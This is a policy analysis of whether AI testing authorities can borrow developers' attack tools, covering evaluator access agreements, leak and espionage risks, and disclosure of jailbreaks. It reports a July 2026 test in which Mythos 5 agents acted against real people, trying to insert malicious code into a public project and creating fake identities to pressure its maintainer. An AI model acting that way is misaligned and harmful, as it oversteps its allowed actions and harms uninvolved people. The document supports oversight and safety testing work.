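No federal law requires American developers to give CAISI a tool, and state laws mainly concern disclosure. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments when they release a new model and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, far below the EU's maximum fine.

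One provision could require OpenAI to describe GPT-Red to California. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. GPT-Red could well belong in such a summary. The state would then learn something about the tool's dangers but would have no right to use it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. That would have raised the question of whether OpenAI had to share GPT-Red, since nobody can replicate a GPT-Red test without it. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, which emphasizes published safety plans and incident reports.

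The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it and then refused to share a tool might be embarrassed but would not break the law.

### Britain

UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, a tool or a description of a developer's tests. Developers give it access voluntarily, so nothing in British law stops OpenAI or Anthropic from withholding new models, as reports in September suggested they might. They can also withhold their attack models.

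In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not yet passed such a law. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a more specific duty in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would have required companies to let accredited outsiders audit their "processes and systems". That might have let an auditor watch a developer use its red-teaming tool. The bill did not have government backing, and letting auditors inspect a tool would not have entitled UK AISI to take it away.

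## How do these arrangements compare with pre-deployment access for evaluators?

Developers let outsiders test their models far more often than they lend out testing tools. Government testers usually get a model shortly before its release, under voluntary agreements, and a tool loan would be voluntary too. Since autumn 2026, a few private evaluators have begun working inside AI companies, where they can see how a developer trains and monitors its models. An authority borrowing a tool could use these evaluators' terms as a guide to what to ask for.

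### CAISI's testing agreements

Several leading developers, including Meta and Amazon, agreed in 2023 to let independent experts check their models for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI and Anthropic later made voluntary agreements with the American testing centre, CAISI. By September 2025, OpenAI had been working with CAISI for more than a year on what its models could do in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. That work later expanded to include searching for security flaws in products such as ChatGPT Agent.

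In May 2026, the Trump administration extended the programme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Rozen and Godoy report that the centre, whose mandate includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, also wants to stop foreign adversaries from corrupting American companies' training data.

The extension matters for tools as well as models, because CAISI could now, in principle, run the same attack on unreleased models from five competing companies. No developer's own red team can do this, so a borrowed attack model might be more useful to CAISI than to the company that built it. But each developer still chooses what to provide. Microsoft, for example, did not specify which models its agreement covers.

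### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's June 2026 order set up a framework for vetting the most advanced AI systems before public release. The government can examine a system for national security risks for up to 30 days. Participation is voluntary, and officials had not fully developed the framework when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol later that month, according to an AP report in the Los Angeles Times.

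The first few weeks showed that a government can press companies hard even when they have no legal duty to comply. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, it called the restriction temporary and objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It released the model more widely in July. Fable 5, which Anthropic had taken offline only days after releasing it, was still unavailable two weeks later. No other developer would have wanted the same treatment, so refusing a review that month would have been a commercial risk.

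Some security experts thought the government had overreacted. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had read an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Officials may have had evidence beyond that analysis, though.

Thirty days is a short time to test safeguards. UK AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards for months in 2025, so a one-month review would have covered only the first few rounds. An automated attacker would help, because it can make thousands of attempts while the staff are still learning how the new model behaves. But the authority would need to have the tool and know how to use it before the month began. If it started negotiating a loan when the model arrived, the legal work could easily take the whole month.

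### UK AISI's lost and regained access

UK AISI also gets models before release under voluntary agreements, but in September 2026 it lost access to at least one of them. In a letter published that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had therefore not singled out UK AISI, but the restriction was a sharp change from April, when the institute was the only foreign government body to test the original Mythos.

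On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly, who relayed the report, asked both companies to confirm it but had received no reply when the article appeared.

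If the report is accurate, the White House asked for a delay, not a permanent ban. A senior American official, also unnamed, told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But UK AISI published findings on the original Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Either the Americans had finished their review unusually early, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

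On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express reports that he named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His statement is good evidence that the institute had regained some access, but it does not show that it had received the new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely.

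Narayan said talks with the United States had made him confident that the testing would continue. He also admitted that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The same caution would apply to a borrowed tool, probably even more so. If the US government was reluctant to let British officials test a model that customers could already use, it might well object to OpenAI sending them GPT-Red. A British authority that depended on hosted access could lose the tool in the middle of an evaluation, even if OpenAI wanted to keep providing it.

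### Private evaluators before 2026

AI companies also invite private organisations to test their models. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that these assessments help check its safety claims and protect against blind spots.

At first, evaluators mostly received models. Before releasing o3 in 2025, OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through development, and the final versions it was considering for launch. The evaluators included METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British institutes, as OpenAI reported in its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). The checkpoints let the evaluators start sooner, and testing the final candidates made their results relevant to what customers would use.

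METR has also reviewed companies' written arguments that their models are safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR its draft report in both redacted and unredacted form, so METR could check whether the missing passages mattered.

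The public could at least find out what kind of material was redacted from METR's report on its GPT-5 evaluation. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, told a reader in a reply that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none affected the conclusions. Readers had to rely on METR rather than OpenAI for that assurance.

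These voluntary reviews had other limits. METR stood by its conclusions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, but wrote that future assessments needed clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A commenter on the report pointed to a footnote acknowledging that a company could silently leave the review at any time. The public would then have no way of knowing that it had started.

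### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried a small version at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. A Reuters report carried by CNA describes the terms.

Each organisation sent one researcher, and the two could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor, and these precautions make that harder. An authority could accept similar precautions if it used a dangerous tool at the developer's offices.

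The publication rules are a worse model. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers cannot find out from them whether anything was removed. For METR, this was a step back from the GPT-5 evaluation. Both nonprofits said they expected greater transparency in future.

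The public also had to wait for the summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. It assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it had existed on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the pilot, so part of the assessment was out of date by the time the summary came out. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

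### How far Anthropic has kept its promise

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same.

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture, an unusual choice. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead work that includes red-teaming models and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic admitted that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

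METR's arrangement comes much closer to the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

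The evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details when they really matter, after internal approval. The evaluators must also keep their work from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

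Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms fix the worst fault of the OpenAI pilot. Anthropic seems to have made concessions to reach them, because Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

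Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. It is developing three levels of access, with METR at the highest. At the middle level, evaluators see less than METR but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. At the lowest level, they investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, starts at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. The partnership with Accenture is also at an early stage, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was only in early discussions in October.

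Anthropic has kept its promise with one evaluator and begun to keep it with the others. It is unclear whether six people are enough. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right that much will go unread, but six people who can choose what to read may still find the most important problems.

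A more basic weakness of the comparison with banks is that a regulator chooses a bank's examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and Accenture itself. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR may well meet that condition, but it is harder to be confident that Accenture does, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and is investing alongside the company it will evaluate.

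### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Depending on the work, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the staff responsible. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the scheme to its commitments under the White House Accord and described it as a first phase.

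Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the largest project. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with six in the METR and Redwood pilot. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's control over them or over later models. OpenAI makes four claims for Apollo to check: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

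The other projects are narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of them at length.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a larger scope because it wanted to survey misalignment broadly. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

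Transluce, a research group, will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and identify what they leave out. The first project lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A follow-up of about eight weeks, with deeper access, is planned for early 2027.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might receive another such offer has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

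### Interviews and redactions at OpenAI

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. This would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem privately.

Apollo also cannot publish a claim just because an employee made it. If an engineer mentioned that the company had skipped a test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over findings that rest on what its staff know.

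OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Those grounds could cover most of what an evaluator would want to see, so Apollo's access depends largely on how often OpenAI uses them.

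### Is this employee-level access?

Critics say that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who could read them would learn which problems worried the staff, and could then look for evidence of those problems. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

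Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. Fired employees may be inclined to judge a company harshly, but Apollo's published terms support their main complaint. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

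OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the promise, since an employee can talk to any colleague and would not normally need the company's permission to hear about a problem. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier without any standards. But the agreements are a large improvement on sending evaluators a finished model, and Apollo's right to describe its limits is much better than what METR and Redwood had in the summer.

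The disagreement continued into December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. The article may describe the terms agreed in November rather than a new restriction, so it is weak evidence that matters had worsened.

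### The schemes side by side

The table compares these schemes with sharing a tool. The last column is mostly inference.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | Embedded assessors | Sharing a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object shared | Models, often with reduced safeguards | Models, and in 2025 some non-public tooling | Models, checkpoints, code, records and conversations with staff | An attack model, dataset or other testing equipment |
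| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements, plus the voluntary review in the June 2026 order | Voluntary agreements and non-binding memoranda | Contracts with the company | Probably a confidentiality or research agreement |
| Timing | Mostly before release, for up to 30 days under the order | Usually before release, but possibly after an American review | During training and internal use, for weeks or months | At any time, and for as long as the tool still works |
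| Depth | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | The same, sometimes with signals from inside the safeguards | How the company trains, tests and monitors its models | How well any reachable model resists one attacker |
| Who controls publication | CAISI, within unpublished terms | UK AISI, within mostly unpublished terms | The evaluator, subject to redactions, or the company at Anthropic's lowest level | Unknown, but the owner would probably want a say |
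| Who sees the results | CAISI, the developer and sometimes other agencies | UK AISI, the developer and sometimes allies or the public | The company in full, the public in part | The authority, and the owner if it hosts the tool and keeps logs |
| Who can withdraw access | The developer | The developer, perhaps at Washington's request | The company, subject to the contract | The owner if it hosts the tool, but hardly anyone once the authority has a copy |

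Access always depends on the developer's consent. The schemes differ much more in what the outsider can say afterwards. METR, a nonprofit, has the strongest terms on this point, under its contract with Anthropic. A government body with far more bargaining power should be able to get terms at least as good.

### Which lessons apply to tools?

The right to disclose limits on access is the easiest term to copy from pre-deployment access agreements. If UK AISI borrowed GPT-Red and OpenAI switched off some kinds of attack, the institute should be free to say so, even if it could not say which ones. Otherwise, readers of its report might think it had tested a model against the whole tool.

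Access to staff would also be as useful for a tool as for a model. The people who built GPT-Red know which types of attack it practised least and which scores come from unreliable grading. An authority that received only the software would have to find this out for itself. Authorities should therefore ask for regular meetings with the developers, like those UK AISI had with OpenAI in 2025, and for the right to quote what they learn there. They should not copy Apollo's attestation rule, because it would let OpenAI decide whether a known weakness of its own tool appeared in the report.

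METR's rule about keeping its teams separate is much harder to apply to an attack model, which can be reused against many systems. The rule works at Anthropic because the team studies one company, so nobody outside the team needs to see that company's secrets. If CAISI borrowed GPT-Red to test models from Google DeepMind and xAI, the same staff would have to see the secrets of both OpenAI's tool and its competitors' weaknesses, even if they kept the results from OpenAI.

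An authority that borrows a red-teaming tool can also use it on models from companies that never agreed to the loan. METR's team at Anthropic studies only Anthropic's models and practices, but an authority with OpenAI's attack model could find flaws in other companies' products. Limits on scope therefore matter more for sharing a tool than for giving access to a single model.

Access to an attack model can also stay useful for longer than access to a model under test. A review of one model loses much of its value when the developer replaces that model, and the authority has to ask for access again. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year. An authority with a good attack model could reuse it on all 20, as long as the attack model still works against new defences. But the authority would still need permission to access each of the 20 models, because it can't test anything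 with the attack model alone.

Access to a model also doesn't give evaluators the skill to attack it. In the school example, an inspector with a pass to the staff room could read all the teachers' notes on how they tested the chatbot and still be very bad at tricking it. Another inspector might borrow the teachers' program for tricking chatbots and try it in every school in the county, without learning which tests any of the schools had skipped. Early access to ChatGPT Agent would likewise have been much less useful to CAISI if its team had lacked hacking skills.

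An authority with its own skilled red-teamers should therefore prioritise deeper access to models, including versions with reduced safeguards. An authority without them would gain more from a red-teaming tool, but would still need staff who could tell whether an attack failed because it was weak or because the model's defences were strong.

Embedded assessors could also test a tool without the developer giving it to a government. Apollo has to check OpenAI's claim that strong red-teaming does not bring out subversive behaviour, and OpenAI has promised it the tools and computing power for independent testing. OpenAI has not said whether these include GPT-Red. If they do, Apollo could test the attack model in OpenAI's offices and report how well it works, and the weights would not have to leave OpenAI.

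## What can go wrong once an authority holds the tool?

An authority that borrows a red-teaming tool might lose control of it during a test or have it stolen. It might also pass the tool to an agency that hacks foreign computers, or use it to find flaws and keep them secret. There seems to be no public case of any of these happening with a borrowed attack model, so the evidence comes from similar cases, such as an accident at UK AISI and the hacking tools that the NSA lost in 2016.

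### Accidents during testing

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which testers had seven AI models attack two mock networks over 122 runs. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

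Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also used a login token that another lab's agent had left in public. Anyone running many copies of an attack tool at once could also find that some copies use what others leave behind.

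The behaviour began on 25 July, but UK AISI's security staff noticed it only on 28 July, when their general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Detection was slow because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour.

UK AISI admits to several mistakes. Errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits. The institute gave the agents no rules for using the internet. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

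The models' behaviour also contributed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Because the 83% depends on that starting point, it is not the rate to expect in a fresh test.

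The July incident shows that a well-funded institute can run dangerous software for three days without noticing what the software is doing. It is not direct evidence about attack tools, because the models that misbehaved were the systems being tested. The risk would vary by tool. An attack dataset does nothing until somebody runs it. GPT-Red mostly writes text for other software to insert, so it may not need internet access. A reduced-refusal model is the closest match to the July incident, because it can act as an agent with some of its protections missing.

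With an attack model, the more likely accident is aiming it at a real target. OpenAI describes such a mistake at Irregular, a company that tests its models. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that website. If an authority made this mistake with GPT-Red, the tool could send working prompt injections to a stranger's AI agent.

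UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of GCHQ.

The developers made changes too. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic also requires outside testers to use hardened environments without internet access and to check whether their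 tasks are possible. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with testers on scope, internet access and stopping rules. In November, the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* recommended short-lived credentials and rehearsed shutdowns, and warned against relying on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

Most of these precautions would work for a borrowed attack tool with little change. However, a test without internet access may underestimate real attackers, who have it. Set-up errors will probably also continue. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in UK AISI's newest mock network gave the models an easier start than intended. That error affected only the mock network, but it suggests that authorities should rely more on live monitoring than on getting every setting right.

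### Theft and leaks

The best-known loss of government hacking tools began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started to publish software that security researchers traced to the NSA. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Windows file sharing to take over a computer without its user doing anything. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya, which used EternalBlue and other methods, followed in June, and a White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. There is still no public explanation of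 how the tools got out.

The EternalBlue case shows that even a secretive and highly skilled agency can lose its tools, and that the damage can fall mostly on people who never knew the tools existed. A leak of an AI attack tool would be less harmful than the EternalBlue leak in some respects and more harmful in others.

AI developers can respond faster than Microsoft could, because they run their most capable models on their own computers and can protect every customer with one update. Microsoft had to wait for hospitals to install its patch. An update does not help people who have downloaded a model or who use products built on old ones. OpenAI's fix was also less complete than Microsoft's, which closed the flaw behind EternalBlue. Training against the fake chain of thought made the attack much rarer but did not stop it. A stolen attack model could also keep looking for new flaws, whereas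 EternalBlue exploited only one.

EternalBlue was easier to use for mass damage than GPT-Red would be. It gave an attacker control of a computer, and WannaCry could then copy itself to another. A prompt injection gives the attacker only the powers of the agent that reads it, and a jailbreak gives only what the model knows or can do. EternalBlue also ran on an ordinary laptop, while GPT-Red needs enough computing power to run a frontier model. A stolen copy of GPT-Red would therefore be useless to most criminals but not to a hostile state, which is also the thief most likely to get past an authority's security.

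A stolen reduced-refusal model might be worse. In the test that Help Net Security describes, GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled took over UK AISI's hardened mock network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. Nobody was defending the network, and UK AISI notes that it was smaller and simpler than most real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over the network every time. A stolen model may therefore fall behind newer ones within months, but a thief who took the latest version could do a lot of damage before then.

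METR provides more recent evidence, although it is not a government body and the cases involve access to models rather than tools. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models. They took the key from an app that a researcher had put online, where a fault had silently turned off the login check, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems. METR had accidentally left some sensitive model outputs accessible, but it believes that nobody took them.

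METR did not notice the theft in March partly because it was used to running very large tests. An authority with an attack tool would have the same difficulty, since the tool is designed to make thousands of automated attempts. A log of only who used the tool, when and how heavily might therefore not reveal a thief. Alerts for unfamiliar targets or locations would probably work better, but the tool's owner could set alerts for targets only if the authority let it see what the targets were.

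Hosted access would limit the damage from a stolen login. METR's remedies, such as spending alerts and keeping public websites separate from internal systems, would also help. An authority that needs its own copy should have security at least as good as the developer's, which a small office may not be able to afford.

### Use by agencies that hack

A civilian testing body could pass a tool like GPT-Red to an agency that breaks into foreign computers, such as the NSA or GCHQ. The agency might want it for attacking AI agents. If a foreign ministry used an AI agent to sort its email, for example, a planted message might get the agent to forward confidential documents. The agency would probably not need GPT-Red to break into servers, because specialised cyber models are better suited to that.

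There seems to be no public evidence that CAISI or UK AISI has passed on a developer's tool for such a purpose, though a transfer would be easy to arrange. CAISI's mandate includes joint evaluations with the intelligence agencies. The NCSC helped review the security design of UK AISI's newest mock network and supported its work after the July incident. This is normal defensive cooperation, and UK AISI would be foolish to refuse the expertise.

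*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes expanding the NSA's role. The NSA and CAISI would set up a permanent process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on models across the industry. The NSA has relevant skills, and a single place to send reports would be useful. But the process would also give an intelligence agency a growing collection of working attacks on every major American model, and the proposal contains no rule against using them for spying.

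Lending a tool for safety testing does not mean agreeing to its use for spying on foreign governments, even if such spying is part of these agencies' lawful work and a democracy may reasonably want the best tools for it. Foreign customers might also stop trusting a company if they learned that its attack model had been used against their AI agents.

Offensive use also makes a leak more likely. Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec suggested the group might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack. Copying a prompt injection would be much easier, because the attack is text and the victim may still have the email that contained it.

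The obvious protection is a contract that limits the tool to defensive testing and names the bodies that may use it. The developer could enforce the contract fairly well with hosted access, but hardly at all against an intelligence agency with its own copy. A complete ban on sharing with such agencies would be too strict, since the NCSC is part of GCHQ and has good reasons to test AI systems. A sensible compromise would let their defensive staff use the tool at the civilian institute, but not take away a copy or the resulting attacks.

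### How the United States decides which flaws to disclose

An authority that finds a flaw with a borrowed tool can report it or keep it to itself. A testing body might keep an attack to check a later fix, but an intelligence agency might keep it to use. EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, shows the danger of keeping an attack for use. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and the agency reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that the exploit had been stolen.

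The US government uses the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw or exploit it, with agencies weighing the case for each. "Equities" are the interests each agency has at stake. The White House published the current charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

The process applies to newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. The agency that finds one sends the NSA, which acts as the secretariat, a description of the flaw, a list of affected products, and a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object.

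The Equities Review Board decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by vote. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security, the CIA and Commerce, which is CAISI's parent department. An agency that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the National Security Council.

The board should disclose a flaw unless there is a demonstrable and overriding interest in using it. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm could follow, and whether the company can fix it. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, and whether the agency could get the same result another way. It also considers relations with companies and foreign governments. If the board chooses disclosure, the company should normally hear about the flaw within seven business days.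 If it chooses secrecy, it reviews the decision every year.

The process has broad exceptions. It does not cover poorly configured devices, misuse of a product's ordinary features, products designed without security, or flaws found through security research that the finder intends to disclose quickly. If a partner agreement or a sensitive operation restricts disclosure, the agency reports the flaw only to the board's chair. The annex that defines these cases is classified.

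The charter requires an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, and Congress has since made reporting a legal requirement. According to the first public figures, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that they had earlier decided to keep. The government did not publish how many it kept, so outsiders cannot work out how often the presumption in favour of disclosure prevails.

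### Could the process cover AI models?

The VEP could already cover ordinary software flaws in AI products, such as the two that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. It probably would not have applied to those, because CAISI was looking for flaws to report to OpenAI, and a board review would only have delayed the fix. The process matters more if the NSA finds a flaw, alone or with CAISI.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections fit the rules less well. An agency that wanted to keep a jailbreak could argue that the technique only misuses a chatbot's ordinary features and so falls outside the process. Companies also dispute what counts as a vulnerability. When CERT/CC, a US-backed centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, published a note on a weakness in AI models, the Chinese developer DeepSeek replied that the weakness was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture.

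The board would also have to decide what counts as one flaw. Suppose the NSA used an attack model to find 5,000 successful prompt injections, all variations on six ideas. The board could review the six ideas but not all 5,000 injections. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI weaknesses into 31 classes. A category as broad as "prompt injection" would be useless to the board. Prompt injection has been public knowledge for years, so nothing in the category would count as new. The fake chain of thought is about the right size, since it was a specific idea with many possible wordings.

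It is harder still to judge whether the company can fix the flaw. CNAS argues that every model is vulnerable in principle, because it learns from examples when to answer and when to refuse, and no set of examples covers everything. If the board accepted this as a reason for secrecy, it could justify withholding almost any jailbreak from the developer. It should instead ask how much harder the attack would become if the developer knew about it. Disclosure may make it much harder, as it did for the fake chain of thought. CNAS also cites a test of Anthropic's defences in January 2026, in which red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak.

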